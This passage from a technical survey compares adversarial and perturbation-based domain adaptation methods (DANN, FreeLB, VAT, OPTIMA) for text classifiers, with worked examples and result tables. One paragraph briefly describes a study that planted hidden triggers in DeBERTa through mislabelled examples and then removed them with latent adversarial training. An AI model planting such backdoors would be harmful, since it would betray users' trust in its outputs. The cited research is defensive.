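| Vernikos and colleagues | BERT, all weights | Paraphrases, same domain, accuracy | text from a third domain | 85.4 | 86.4 to 87.5 | 5 |
| Wu and Choudhury | Gemma-2b, LoRA | English to three languages, accuracy | yes | 62.1 | 66.1 | 3 |
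| Tran and colleagues | FinBERT frozen, small network on top | Financial news, F1 | yes | 90.2 | 79.6 | 1 |
| Harkare and colleagues | RoBERTa, all weights | Tweets, F1 | no | not reported for these sources | 68.8 | 8 |
| Fomin | Llama-3.1-8B frozen, probe | Held-out prompt datasets, accuracy | no | 81.8 | about 82.2 | several |

### Why the gains are small and uneven

Wright and Augenstein's explanation, that pretraining already makes models robust, accounts well for the lack of gains on reviews. It fits the agreement between their single-product models, Tran and colleagues' flat results on film reviews, and DANN's better results on Ryu and Lee's harder pairs. A robust encoder should make the discriminator unnecessary, but that does not explain why DANN lost accuracy on all twelve of Karouzos and colleagues' pairs. DANN has also not made up the difference where pretraining clearly falls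 short, as on tweets or unfamiliar prompt attacks.

The idea that the discriminator removes useful features explains those losses better. Karouzos and colleagues found that errors on source reviews rose along with errors on target reviews, as one would expect if the encoder lost information about sentiment along with information about the product. Fomin's experiment with the 16 directions is the strongest evidence, because it removes the signs of the dataset without any adversarial training and still does damage. The explanation also fits the success of distillation, which keeps the encoder close to its earlier predictions. Unstable training is another possible cause in the experiments on BERT, where flipping could do the same damage even if sentiment and product were perfectly separable. Unstable training would call for a steadier optimiser and the removal of useful features for a different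 objective, but no study here separates the two causes.

Surface style is the weakest of the three explanations. Besides the problem with the tweets, Wu and Choudhury's results are evidence against it. English and Korean look very different, yet the critic brought accuracy in Korean, Thai and Chinese up to the level of training on target labels. The critic was trained with unlabelled target text, which Harkare and colleagues did not use. The differences between its domains were also unrelated to the preference labels, whereas in Fomin's data the dataset often determined the label. This link between domain and label seems to matter more than any other difference between these studies, including how unlike the domains look. A direct test would adapt RoBERTa from reviews to tweets, using unlabelled tweets and the same class proportions in both domains, and compare it with ordinary training on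 the same reviews.

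## Finding a small perturbation by projected gradient ascent

In latent perturbation, adding a random vector to a review helps only a little, so researchers search for one that raises a chosen loss as much as possible. That loss can come from the label head, as in the methods below, or partly from a domain discriminator.

### Why researchers perturb vectors and not words

A word can't be changed slightly, so Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow (2016), in *Adversarial Training Methods for Semi-Supervised Text Classification*, perturbed the word embeddings instead. Replacing whole words can change the label. Zhu, Cheng and colleagues (2019), in *FreeLB*, point out that a word's meaning depends on its context, so a person would have to check the new sentences. They instead perturb the embeddings only slightly and assume that the label stays the same.

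A perturbed embedding usually doesn't match any word, and an attacker who types words normally can't change the embeddings directly. Miyato and colleagues therefore proposed their method as a regulariser rather than a defence against attacks.

### The algorithm

The search needs a loss $\ell(\delta)$, a perturbation radius $\varepsilon$, a step size $\eta$ and a number of steps $K$. Guo, Li and Yu (2022), in *Improving the Sample Efficiency of Prompt Tuning with Domain Adaptation*, use it in this form:

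1. **Start.** Draw a random $\delta$ with length at most $\varepsilon$.
2. **Gradient.** Run the model on $E(x) + \delta$ and compute $g = \nabla_\delta\, \ell(\delta)$.
3. **Step.** Move uphill by a fixed length: $\delta \leftarrow \delta + \eta\, g / \lVert g \rVert$.
4. **Projection.** Return to the allowed ball: $\delta \leftarrow \varepsilon\delta / \max(\varepsilon, \lVert \delta \rVert)$.
5. **Repeat.** Carry out steps 2 to 4 $K$ times in all.
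6. **Model update.** Hold $\delta$ fixed and take one ordinary descent step on the model's weights, with a loss that includes the perturbed example.

Step 3 divides by $\lVert g \rVert$ because gradients vary greatly in size. A review that the model classifies with near certainty has a tiny gradient and would barely move without this division. The projection leaves $\delta$ unchanged if its length is at most $\varepsilon$, since the maximum in the formula is then $\varepsilon$. Otherwise, it shortens $\delta$ to length $\varepsilon$ and keeps its direction.

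Take a perturbation with only two coordinates, let $\varepsilon = \eta = 0.05$, and start at zero. Suppose the first gradient is $(3, 4)$. Its length is 5, so the normalised gradient is $(0.6, 0.8)$ and the step gives

$$\delta = 0.05 \times (0.6,\, 0.8) = (0.03,\, 0.04).$$

This vector has length 0.05, so the projection leaves it alone. Suppose the gradient at the new point is $(1, 0)$. The step gives $(0.08, 0.04)$, which has length 0.089 and lies outside the ball. The projection multiplies it by $0.05/0.089 \approx 0.56$:

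$$\delta \approx (0.045,\, 0.022).$$

The second step turned the perturbation towards the new gradient without lengthening it. If the gradient had pointed the same way both times, the second step would have changed nothing. Extra steps therefore help only to the extent that the loss is curved within the ball. A real perturbation of a 100-token review in BERT base has 76,800 coordinates.

### Which loss to raise

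Zhu and colleagues' method, FreeLB, searches for the small change $\delta$ that most increases the label loss, $-\log P(y \mid E(x)+\delta)$, and so most lowers the probability of the correct label. Training then raises that probability. The method needs labels, so the shop could use it only on book reviews.

Virtual adversarial training (VAT) raises the change in the model's own prediction. Miyato, Maeda and colleagues (2017), in *Virtual Adversarial Training*, measure this with the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two sets of probabilities agree and grows as they differ:

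$$\ell_{\mathrm{KL}}(\delta) = \sum_k P(k \mid E(x)) \,\log \frac{P(k \mid E(x))}{P(k \mid E(x)+\delta)} .$$

The formula contains no label, so the shop could also apply VAT to its electronics reviews. "Virtual" refers to the model's current prediction, which replaces the missing label.

VAT can't start gradient ascent from a zero perturbation, because the divergence is at its minimum there and its gradient is zero. Near zero, the divergence is approximately $\tfrac12 \delta^\top H \delta$, where $H$ is the matrix of its second derivatives, and the direction that increases it most is the eigenvector of $H$ with the largest eigenvalue. Miyato and colleagues' 2017 method takes a random vector of length 0.000001, computes the gradient there, and moves the full distance $\varepsilon$ along it. That gradient is nearly $H$ times the random vector, so repeating the gradient computation turns the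 vector further towards that eigenvector.

The random start also determines the direction of the search. Suppose a two-class model gives a review a 90% probability of being positive. Lowering its score by 1 produces a divergence of 0.059, while raising it by 1 produces only 0.035. If the random start raises the score, gradient ascent raises it further, and the search ends at the weaker perturbation. Gradient ascent on the label loss avoids this because it always moves the review away from its correct label.

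The first text results are from 2016, two years before BERT. Miyato, Dai and Goodfellow used an LSTM (a recurrent network) that they had pretrained on the task's own labelled and unlabelled text. The table gives error rates in per cent.

| Perturbation | IMDb film reviews | Amazon electronics reviews | Rotten Tomatoes film-review snippets |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7.39 | 6.24 | 17.9 |
| Label loss | 6.21 | 5.61 | 16.8 |
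| Change in prediction (VAT) | 5.91 | 5.54 | 19.1 |

On IMDb, adding random noise to the labelled and unlabelled examples lowered the error only to 6.78%. In a high-dimensional space, a random vector is nearly perpendicular to the gradient, so it hardly changes the loss.

The training also changed the embeddings. In the model trained without perturbations, "bad" was the third-nearest neighbour of "good", since the two words appear in similar sentences. After VAT it was the 21st, because a model can't keep its prediction steady under small changes to the embeddings if such a change turns "good" into "bad".

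The failure on Rotten Tomatoes could happen to the shop too, since it would also have few labels and a lot of unlabelled text from elsewhere. Rotten Tomatoes had 9,596 labelled training snippets, and the unlabelled text was 7.9 million Amazon film reviews, from a different source. Miyato and colleagues suspect that the unlabelled loss overwhelmed the label loss, so the model learned to make consistent predictions at the expense of accuracy.

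### What the training does to the decision boundary

The *decision boundary* is the set of vectors where the classifier switches from one class to another. If it passes close to a training review, a short perturbation can move the review across it, which raises either loss. Training on such perturbations pushes the boundary away from the reviews. Guo and colleagues picture the result as a smooth line that replaces a zigzag one and runs through regions with few examples. A zigzag boundary fits chance patterns in the source data, so a smooth one is more likely to put an electronics review on the same side as the book reviews nearest to it.

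Yi, Hou and colleagues (2021), in *Improved OOD Generalization via Adversarial Training and Pre-training*, turn this into a theorem ("OOD" stands for out-of-distribution). Let $\kappa$ be the largest change in loss that a perturbation of length $2r$ can cause, averaged over the $n$ training examples. Consider every target distribution $Q$ that somebody could produce by moving each source example a distance of at most $r$. With probability at least $1-\theta$, the worst average loss over these distributions differs from the training loss by at most

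$$\kappa + M\sqrt{\frac{(2d)^{\,2D/r^2+1}\log 2 + 2\log(1/\theta)}{n}},$$

where $M$ is the largest possible loss, $d$ the number of input coordinates and $D$ the diameter of the data. Adversarial training lowers $\kappa$.

The theorem gives no useful guarantee for the shop's classifier. For 2,000 book reviews of 100 tokens each, the second term is more than seven times $M$ even with the exponent at its minimum of 1. Yi and colleagues also state that the bound is uninformative for distributions far from the source, giving photographs and cartoons as an example. Book and electronics reviews are far apart in this sense. In one check, Zhu and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 1% of the length of a text's embedding matrix. Replacing a single word in a 100-token review would typically move that matrix by about 10% of its length, so no ball of radius $\varepsilon$ around a book review contains an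 electronics review.

Any benefit on new domains must therefore come indirectly, from a boundary that fits the source data less closely. Guo and colleagues' results can be used to check for such a benefit, because they ran FreeLB and VAT as baselines on source text alone. They trained a soft prompt for a frozen T5-large, a language model from Google, and chose settings without target labels. The first two rows are for recognising paraphrases, and the others are for judging whether one sentence follows from another. The figures are percentage accuracies on the target, averaged over three runs.

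| Source → target | No perturbation | FreeLB | VAT |
|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC (news) → QQP (Quora questions) | 60.9 | 63.1 | 64.8 |
| QQP → MRPC | 65.7 | 69.4 | 68.9 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 79.2 | 81.8 | 81.0 |
| MNLI → SICK | 51.8 | 52.2 | 51.4 |
| MNLI → CB | 63.2 | 67.8 | 67.8 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 75.6 | 77.5 | 77.1 |
| SNLI → SICK | 52.7 | 52.9 | 51.8 |
| SNLI → CB | 47.6 | 47.5 | 45.8 |
| Mean | 62.1 | 64.0 | 63.6 |

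FreeLB raised accuracy by 1.9 points on average, and VAT by 1.5. FreeLB also raised accuracy on the source domains' test sets by 1.0 to 3.0 points, so much of its gain probably comes from ordinary protection against overfitting. The gains disappear on the hardest pairs, where accuracy without perturbation is about 50%. The CB results are weak evidence because its test set has only 56 examples. Guo and colleagues doubt that a smooth boundary is better when the two domains differ greatly.

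In *TPN*, Zhang and Kang (2024) measured a gain only on the new domain. They trained BERT to extract relations between people, places and other entities from Wikipedia articles, given only a few examples of each relation, and tested it on scientific papers. Over five runs, FreeLB raised F1 on the papers from 3.98 to 5.00 out of 100 with one example document, and from 4.48 to 5.93 with three. On Wikipedia text, F1 went from 9.12 to 8.80 with one document and from 8.64 to 8.68 with three. The relative gain on the papers is large, but a model with an F1 of 6 is still nearly useless. Zhang and Kang call their method virtual adversarial training, although it uses the true labels.

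A smoother model can be less accurate. Zhu and colleagues fine-tuned RoBERTa to recognise paraphrases and measured how much a small perturbation could raise the loss. The median rise was 0.0102 after ordinary training and 0.0036 after FreeLB, but accuracy was lower with FreeLB, at 91.17% compared with 91.67%. On two other tasks the FreeLB model was both smoother and more accurate. Across GLUE, where training and test texts mostly come from the same domains, FreeLB raised BERT's score from 78.3 to 79.4 in 2019.

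Newer work has not gone far beyond these figures. The survey *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026) states that FreeLB improves generalisation in most scenarios, citing the 2019 paper. *Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (2026) analyses embedding perturbation in a simplified mathematical model of a language model. *Adversarial Training Improves Generalization Under Distribution Shifts in Bird Sound Classification* (2025) reports a benefit for sound recordings. The best measurements for text classifiers on new domains are still those of Guo and colleagues and of Zhang and Kang, but neither group used models as strong as those of 2026.

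### Choosing K, ε and η

Each ascent step takes one forward-backward pass through the model. Training on both the original and the perturbed example adds two more, so a batch with $K$ ascent steps takes $K+2$ passes, compared with one in ordinary training. With $K = 3$, the shop's run of 375 training steps takes 1,875 passes instead of 375.

FreeLB saves some of this computation because the backward pass that computes the gradient on $\delta$ also yields the gradient on the model's weights with almost no extra work. FreeLB averages these weight gradients over the $K$ steps and updates the weights once, for a total of $K$ passes. This is like training on a batch $K$ times as large, made of copies with different perturbations. Dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, can interfere because each step searches against a slightly different network. When Zhu and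 colleagues kept the same parts switched off throughout the $K$ steps, RoBERTa's accuracy on one GLUE task rose from 87.1% to 88.1%.

A few steps are often enough. In Miyato and colleagues' image experiments, VAT's error was 14.18% with one step, 14.19% with two and 14.25% with four. They caution that this depends on the data and the model.

The radius $\varepsilon$ matters more. For small $\varepsilon$, VAT's penalty grows with $\varepsilon^2$, so doubling the radius has the same effect as quadrupling the penalty's weight. Miyato and colleagues therefore fixed the weight at 1 and tuned only $\varepsilon$. If $\varepsilon$ is too large, the model learns to give the same answer for inputs that no longer resemble real ones, and accuracy falls. For text, the effect of a given radius also depends on the scale of the embeddings. A model can make any fixed $\varepsilon$ ineffective by learning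 larger embeddings, so the 2016 method rescales them to mean 0 and variance 1.

The step size $\eta$ has to suit the number of steps $K$ and the radius $\varepsilon$, because a perturbation that starts at zero can reach the edge of the ball only if $K\eta \ge \varepsilon$. Zhang and Kang's settings, three steps of 0.15 with a radius of 0.45, just meet this condition.

### Which layer to perturb

Sun, Lu and Ling (2023) argue in *Domain Adaptation with Adversarial Training on Penultimate Activations* for perturbing the representation $z$, the last vector before the label head. They trained a network on labelled source images, then adapted it with a VAT loss on unlabelled target images.

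They argue, in part, that searching over $z$ is easier because only a linear layer lies between $z$ and the prediction, so the gradient takes little compute to calculate and the best direction is simple to find. A perturbation of the input image, by contrast, has about 150,000 coordinates and passes through the whole network.

They also argue that perturbing $z$ fits the goal better. The label head's weights hardly change during adaptation, so the boundary barely moves, and adaptation has to move the target vectors away from it. On Office-Home, which has pictures of 65 kinds of object in four styles, accuracy was 73.8% whether or not the head was frozen.

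Their best evidence is an experiment that separates the perturbation from the path of the gradient. Split the encoder into an early part $f^a$ and a late part $f^b$. A perturbation $r$ between them shifts the last vector by

$$r' = f^b(f^a(x) + r) - f(x).$$

Adding $r'$ directly to $z$ as a constant gives the same prediction and loss as adding $r$ in the middle, but a different weight update, because the gradient flows through the vector of the original image rather than that of the perturbed one. Training with $r'$ gave much higher accuracy. Sun and colleagues explain that it directly improves the vectors of the images the model has to classify.

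On Office-Home, VAT on the input images reached 66.1%, perturbing $z$ reached 73.8%, and perturbing $z$ after scaling it to length 1 reached 75.0%. All three runs used the same framework and settings, which may have suited perturbing the last layer better than perturbing the input.

The case is weaker for the shop's two classes. Let $w$ be the difference between the label head's weights for "positive" and "negative", let $s$ be the score that it gives a review, and let $y$ be $+1$ or $-1$. The label loss is $-\log \sigma(ys)$, and its gradient on $z$ is always a multiple of $w$. The worst perturbation is therefore $-\varepsilon y w / \lVert w \rVert$ for every review with label $y$, and the loss becomes

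$$-\log \sigma\big(ys - \varepsilon \lVert w \rVert\big).$$

The search finds this perturbation in one step, but the perturbation is not specific to the review. Training only requires a wider margin, which the encoder can produce by making $z$ longer unless the researcher fixes its length. With 65 classes, the nearest boundary differs from image to image, so the perturbation carries more information.

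The goal may not carry over either. Moving target vectors away from the boundary makes predictions more confident, whether they are right or wrong. On the three-class collection, where unadapted BERT gets almost half of the electronics reviews wrong, this training would strengthen almost as many wrong predictions as right ones. The perturbation is also not small, since Sun and colleagues set $\varepsilon$ to 30 for vectors whose average length is about 30.

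Experiments on text have favoured perturbing early layers over the embeddings. *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training* (2024) fine-tuned DeBERTa-v3-large, a 24-layer relative of BERT, to recognise descriptions of people being injured. The study used mislabelled examples to plant eight hidden triggers in the model, then trained the model on clean data with perturbations. Perturbing the third layer gave a better trade-off between ordinary accuracy and robustness than perturbing the embeddings, across much of the range tested. *Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) perturbed the fourth layer of Meta's language model Llama 2 7B because earlier work had found that setting best.

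These results agree with Sun and colleagues that the input is a poor place to perturb, but the tests measured robustness to triggers and attacks, not accuracy on a new domain. If the shop fine-tunes all of BERT on two classes, an early layer is the better one to try first, because a perturbation there can differ between reviews.

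## Moving source examples toward the target domain

FreeLB and VAT both perturb examples to raise a loss that comes from the label head. Gradient ascent can also raise the loss of a domain discriminator. For a book review, this produces a copy that keeps its label but that the discriminator gives a lower probability of being a book review. Training on such copies might prepare the classifier for electronics reviews, and unlike DANN, it doesn't require the encoder to hide which product a review is about.

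### Approaching the boundary and crossing it

Suppose the discriminator is linear and gives a vector $z$ the probability $\sigma(w \cdot z)$ of coming from the source domain. Let $w = (0.6,\, 0.8)$, and let $z = (1,\, 1)$ be the vector of a book review. Its score $w \cdot z$ is 1.4, which gives a probability of 0.80. The discriminator's boundary is the line where the score is 0. Since $w$ has length 1, the review's distance from that line is also 1.4.

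The loss $-\log \sigma(w \cdot z)$ has the gradient $-0.20\,w$ at this point, so the steepest way to raise it is to move straight against the weights:

$$\delta = -\varepsilon\, \frac{w}{\lVert w \rVert} .$$

With $\varepsilon = 0.5$, the perturbation is $(-0.3,\, -0.4)$, which moves the copy to $(0.7,\, 0.6)$. Its score is 0.9 and its probability is 0.71. The copy is closer to the boundary but still on the source side.

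| Radius ε | Copy | Score | Probability of "source" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (1, 1) | 1.4 | 0.80 |
| 0.5 | (0.7, 0.6) | 0.9 | 0.71 |
| 1 | (0.4, 0.2) | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 1.4 | (0.16, −0.12) | 0 | 0.50 |
| 2 | (−0.2, −0.6) | −0.6 | 0.35 |

The copy crosses only when $\varepsilon$ is larger than the review's distance from the boundary. The probability alone doesn't determine that distance. If training doubles both weights, the review's probability becomes 0.94, but it is still 1.4 away from the boundary. A perturbation of length 0.5 then lowers the probability to 0.86.

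A radius that is too large can make the label wrong. Suppose the first coordinate measures how much a review praises the product. At $\varepsilon = 2$, this coordinate falls from 1 to −0.2, and "positive" may then be the wrong label for the copy. At $\varepsilon = 0.5$, it falls only to 0.7.

A copy can also cross the boundary without ending up among the electronics reviews. Moving against the weights doesn't change the copy's position along the boundary, $0.8z_1 - 0.6z_2$, which is 0.2 for every copy in the table. If electronics reviews have values near 5 on that axis, even the last copy is far from all of them.

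### Perturbing stored vectors against two classifiers

The idea of perturbing examples against a discriminator and a label head together goes back to image classification, where Liu, Long and colleagues (2019), in *Transferable Adversarial Training*, used it to avoid the increase in joint error $J$ that DANN causes. To measure $J$, they took the vectors from an unadapted image network, DANN and another adversarial method, and trained a new classifier on each set with labels from both domains. $J$ was substantially higher for the two adversarial methods, so they froze the encoder, which leaves $J$ unchanged, and trained only a small label head and a discriminator on the stored vectors.

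For a source vector, each step of the search is

$$z \;\leftarrow\; z + \beta\, \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_d + \beta\, \nabla_z \mathcal{L}_y - \gamma\, \nabla_z\, \mathrm{dist}(z, z_0),$$

where $z_0$ is the original vector, $\mathcal{L}_d$ the domain loss and $\mathcal{L}_y$ the label loss. The last term pulls the copy back toward its original and does the job of the ball. Target vectors have no labels, so their update leaves out the label term. Ten steps are typical. The label head then trains to give the correct label for source vectors and their copies, and to give the same prediction for a target vector and its copy. The discriminator trains on all the copies as well, because they would otherwise drift without limit.

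A single perturbation has to combine the two gradients. Suppose the review at $(1,\, 1)$ is positive and the label head has weights $(0.8,\, -0.6)$, which give "positive" a probability of 0.55. The label gradient has length 0.45 and the domain gradient 0.20. A step of length 0.5 along their sum lowers the probability of "positive" to 0.44, but it lowers the probability of "source" only to 0.77, compared with 0.71 for a step of the same length along the domain gradient alone.

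In practice the imbalance can be much worse. Yang, Xu and colleagues (2019), in *An Adversarial Perturbation Oriented Domain Adaptation Approach for Semantic Segmentation*, applied the method to labelling every pixel of a street scene. The label gradient and the distance gradient alternately exceeded each other by several orders of magnitude. Fixed weights could not correct this because the sizes kept changing from step to step. Yang, Xu and colleagues instead reduced each gradient to its signs, +1 or −1 per coordinate, before adding them. For adaptation from a video game to photographs, the average overlap between predicted and true regions was 36.6% without adaptation, 41.4% with ordinary adversarial alignment and 45.9% with their method.

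A confident discriminator makes the problem more likely. In the example, a discriminator with weights ten times as large has a domain gradient of about 0.000008. Normalising this gradient alone would still recover its direction, but if it is first added to a label gradient of 0.45, it has almost no effect on the result.

Liu and colleagues tested their method on Office-31, which contains photographs of office objects from three sources. Mean accuracy over six pairs of domains was 76.1% without adaptation, 82.7% with DANN, 87.5% with CDAN and 88.4% with their method. Their method's accuracy fell to 85.8% without the label gradient in the search, and to 86.8% without the domain gradient. Moving examples toward the other domain therefore accounted for 1.6 points of the 12.3-point gain over no adaptation. If the version without the domain gradient followed the formulas exactly, its copies of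 target examples were identical to the originals, and its whole gain came from source images.

They also report that the proxy A-distance for one pair fell from 1.86 with the unadapted vectors to 1.44 with DANN and 1.04 with their method. But the 1.04 is for the perturbed copies. The real vectors didn't move, so the divergence in Ben-David and colleagues' bound is unchanged.

Their only text experiment used the two-class Amazon benchmark. With word counts as input, mean accuracy was 76.0% for a linear classifier without adaptation and 82.4% for their method. For books to electronics, the figures were 74.8% and 80.1%. They took their DANN figures from Ganin and colleagues, so they probably did not rerun DANN under the same conditions. Using vectors from an autoencoder, a network that learns to restore deleted words, raised their method's accuracy to 86.3% on average and 85.9% for books to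 electronics. BERT without adaptation reaches 87.18% on that pair.

### Giving the domain loss to the perturbation

Guo and colleagues applied the idea to pretrained language models in a method called OPTIMA. As in their FreeLB and VAT runs, they trained only a soft prompt and kept T5-large's 770 million weights frozen. The soft prompt has 100 vectors of 1,024 numbers each, or about 102,000 trainable parameters. The model receives the soft prompt, a short hand-written prompt and the text, and outputs one of a few fixed words such as "yes" or "no".

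The discriminator is a single linear layer on T5's output vector. Its loss on a perturbed source text is

$$\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(\delta) = -\log P(\text{source} \mid x + \delta),$$

and the search looks for

$$\delta^* = \underset{\lVert \delta \rVert \le \varepsilon}{\arg\max}\; \big[\, \ell_{\mathrm{KL}}(\delta) + \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}(\delta) \,\big] .$$

The first term is VAT's loss, which measures how much the perturbation changes the model's own prediction. Without the second term, the method is VAT on source text, so comparing the full method's results with VAT's tests what the discriminator adds. One training step runs as follows.

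1. Draw a batch of labelled source texts and a batch of unlabelled target texts.
2. For each source text, start from a random perturbation and take $K$ steps of projected gradient ascent on $\ell_{\mathrm{KL}} + \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$.
3. Hold the perturbations fixed and update the soft prompt to lower the label loss on the original source texts plus $\ell_{\mathrm{KL}}(\delta^*)$.
4. Update the discriminator to label source texts and their perturbed copies as "source" and target texts as "target".

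The target texts appear only in step 4. They influence the discriminator, which influences the direction of $\delta$, and $\delta$ determines where the soft prompt has to keep its predictions steady. Guo and colleagues reason that the classifier needs a smooth decision boundary only near target text, so the perturbations should explore the region where the two domains are similar.

In DANN, the reversed domain gradient updates the trainable weights directly. Here those weights are the soft prompt, whose 102,000 parameters would have to both classify the text and hide its domain, and the two losses can conflict. OPTIMA uses the domain gradient only to compute the perturbation, which it discards after each step, and trains the soft prompt only on the label and smoothness losses. Guo and colleagues suspect that a soft prompt's small capacity makes the conflict in DANN worse. Their results fit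 this, but they did not vary the prompt's length, which would have tested it directly.

The perturbation is applied to the embeddings, but the discriminator acts on the output, after all the layers of T5. In the linear example, a copy crosses the boundary when $\varepsilon$ exceeds its distance from the boundary. Here that rule applies to how far the output vector moves, not to $\varepsilon$, and two texts with the same $\varepsilon$ can move by very different amounts. The paper reports neither its value of $\varepsilon$ nor the share of copies that crossed. With a small $\varepsilon$, most copies probably only approached the boundary.

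Anyone who implements OPTIMA will notice that the paper's equations and its algorithm box use different symbols. The equations take the gradient of $\ell_{\mathrm{KL}} + \ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$, while the update line in the box has $\ell_{\mathrm{KL}} + \ell_{\mathrm{disc}}$. The discriminator's full training loss is

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{disc}} = -\log P(\text{source} \mid x_s + \delta) - \log P(\text{source} \mid x_s) - \log P(\text{target} \mid x_t),$$

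averaged over the batch. Only the first term contains $\delta$, and it equals $\ell_{\mathrm{adv}}$. If $\ell_{\mathrm{disc}}$ stands for this loss, both versions produce the same direction, apart from a constant factor on the domain term if the code averages over the batch. The same mismatch is in the doctoral thesis by Guo (2023), *Data-Efficient Domain Adaptation for Pretrained Language Models*. Its algorithm also trains on the perturbation from one step before the last, which would waste the final ascent step.

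### Results on eight pairs of datasets

Guo and colleagues tested OPTIMA on the same eight pairs of datasets as FreeLB and VAT. Two of these pairs use MRPC and QQP, which are paraphrase datasets. The researchers trained each method on the full source dataset with three random seeds. In the zero-shot test, they applied the soft prompt to the target dataset without further training. In the few-shot test, they trained it further on eight labelled target examples per class and chose the best checkpoint with another eight per class. They drew these examples sixteen times, which with the three seeds made 48 runs per pair.

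The table gives accuracy in per cent. The second column is the accuracy of always giving the most common answer in the target test set.

| Source → target | Constant answer | Zero-shot VAT | Zero-shot DANN | Zero-shot OPTIMA | Few-shot VAT | Few-shot DANN | Few-shot OPTIMA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MRPC → QQP | 63 | 64.8 | 63.9 | 68.9 | 66.2 | 63.4 | 69.1 |
| QQP → MRPC | 68 | 68.9 | 63.6 | 71.2 | 69.6 | 68.0 | 71.2 |
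| MNLI → SNLI | 34 | 81.0 | 72.4 | 82.1 | 80.9 | 71.1 | 82.1 |
| MNLI → SICK | 57 | 51.4 | 61.9 | 55.2 | 72.7 | 73.4 | 74.8 |
| MNLI → CB | 50 | 67.8 | 59.8 | 68.3 | 68.7 | 66.9 | 71.2 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 35 | 77.1 | 70.3 | 79.1 | 74.9 | 73.1 | 78.4 |
| SNLI → SICK | 57 | 51.8 | 51.5 | 53.8 | 68.6 | 69.0 | 73.3 |
| SNLI → CB | 50 | 45.8 | 42.3 | 49.4 | 59.0 | 55.7 | 64.8 |
| Mean | | 63.6 | 60.7 | 66.0 | 70.1 | 67.6 | 73.1 |

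OPTIMA beat VAT on every pair in both tests, by 2.4 points on average without target labels and by 3.0 with a few. A soft prompt trained without any perturbation averaged 62.1% and 69.5% in the two tests, so most of OPTIMA's gain over ordinary training comes from the domain term. In the image results, by contrast, the domain gradient added little. The paper has no control with randomly assigned domain labels, which would show whether the gain comes from information about the target or just from a more varied perturbation.

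Several of OPTIMA's gains are small enough to be noise. In the few-shot test from MNLI to SNLI, OPTIMA reached 82.1%, FreeLB 81.5% and VAT 80.9%, with standard deviations of 0.7 to 0.9 points. Without target labels, OPTIMA led FreeLB by 0.3 points on this pair. From MNLI to CB, it led VAT by 0.5 points, less than the effect of one of the 56 test examples. Its lead from SNLI to MNLI is more reliable, at 1.6 points over FreeLB with a spread of at most 0.5.

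Guo and colleagues report that OPTIMA's few-shot lead over all the other methods is statistically significant on every pair except the two with SICK as the target. They calculated significance from the sixteen draws of labelled examples, all of which started from the same three soft prompts per method, so the test accounts for random variation in the choice of examples but hardly any from the source training.

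With QQP as the source, OPTIMA with four labelled MRPC examples per class reached 70.5%, about the same as full fine-tuning of T5-large on 128 examples per class (70.1%). This comparison is the paper's main evidence that OPTIMA needs few labels, but neither result is good, because answering "yes" to every MRPC pair gives about 68%.

DANN did worse than training without perturbations on six of the eight zero-shot pairs. One exception is MNLI to SICK, where DANN reached 61.9% and OPTIMA 55.2%, although the paper's text puts OPTIMA ahead on every target. DANN was also the only method to beat always answering "neutral" on SICK. This may be partly because it answered "neutral" more often, since nothing else in the results suggests that DANN suits this task. In the thesis, Guo omits DANN from the zero-shot table and gives lower figures for OPTIMA on SICK, 53.2% from MNLI and 53.1% from SNLI. Those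 figures reduce OPTIMA's lead over training without perturbations to 1.4 and 0.4 points, respectively.

Differences in class shares may explain part of DANN's trouble with paraphrases. About 68% of the MRPC test pairs are paraphrases, compared with 37% in QQP. If the two domains had perfectly matched vectors, the error rates on them would sum to at least 0.31. OPTIMA doesn't train the soft prompt to match the domains, so this lower bound doesn't apply to it. Its two largest gains over training without perturbations are on transfers between these two datasets.

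The worst result was on the transfer from SNLI to CB. With only a hand-written prompt and no training, T5-large gets 55.4% on CB. After training on 549,367 SNLI examples, every method scored lower than that in the zero-shot test, from 42.3% for DANN to 49.4% for OPTIMA. Eight labelled CB examples per class then raised OPTIMA to 64.8%, while a soft prompt trained on the same examples without source data reached only 38.3%. The source training had evidently taught the model something useful, but this improved its accuracy on CB only after it saw some labels.

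### How similar the domains have to be

Guo and colleagues expect OPTIMA to help only when the source and target domains differ, but not extremely. If their distributions are identical, the discriminator has nothing to learn and the method reduces to plain adversarial training. If the distributions are extremely different, transfer is unlikely to help. They also expect OPTIMA's advantage to shrink once the target domain has plenty of labels.

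They measured similarity with TF-IDF, which represents a text by its word counts and gives rare words more weight. They merged all the texts in each class into one document, then scored the similarity between each source class and each target class from 0 to 1. The table shows the range of those similarities and OPTIMA's zero-shot gain over training without perturbations.

| Source → target | Similarity between classes | Accuracy without perturbation | Gain with OPTIMA |
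|---|---|---|---|
| SNLI → CB | 0.26 to 0.43 | 47.6 | +1.8 |
| MNLI → SICK | 0.34 to 0.42 | 51.8 | +3.4 |
| MRPC → QQP | 0.46 to 0.55 | 60.9 | +8.0 |
| QQP → MRPC | 0.48 to 0.52 | 65.7 | +5.5 |
| SNLI → MNLI | 0.48 to 0.57 | 75.6 | +3.5 |
| MNLI → SNLI | 0.56 to 0.64 | 79.2 | +2.9 |
| MNLI → CB | 0.56 to 0.71 | 63.2 | +5.1 |
| SNLI → SICK | 0.59 to 0.68 | 52.7 | +1.1 |

The CB rows support the idea that similarity matters. CB shares far more vocabulary with MNLI than with SNLI, and transfer from MNLI started higher and gained more. SICK is a counterexample because it is much more similar to SNLI than to MNLI, yet accuracy was about the same from either source. The largest gains are in the middle of the range, as Guo and colleagues would predict, but both come from paraphrase pairs, so the task may explain them as well as the distance does.

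They attribute the failure on CB to a mismatch between classes. By word overlap, for instance, the "neutral" texts in SNLI are more similar to the "yes" texts in CB (0.43) than to CB's own "neutral" texts (0.30). This measure is rough, because the CB test set has only five "neutral" texts and a very short document has low similarity to almost anything. The most striking improvement for any class was on the same five texts. With eight labelled examples per class, accuracy on them rose from 36% without perturbations to 74% with OPTIMA, or about two more correct answers.

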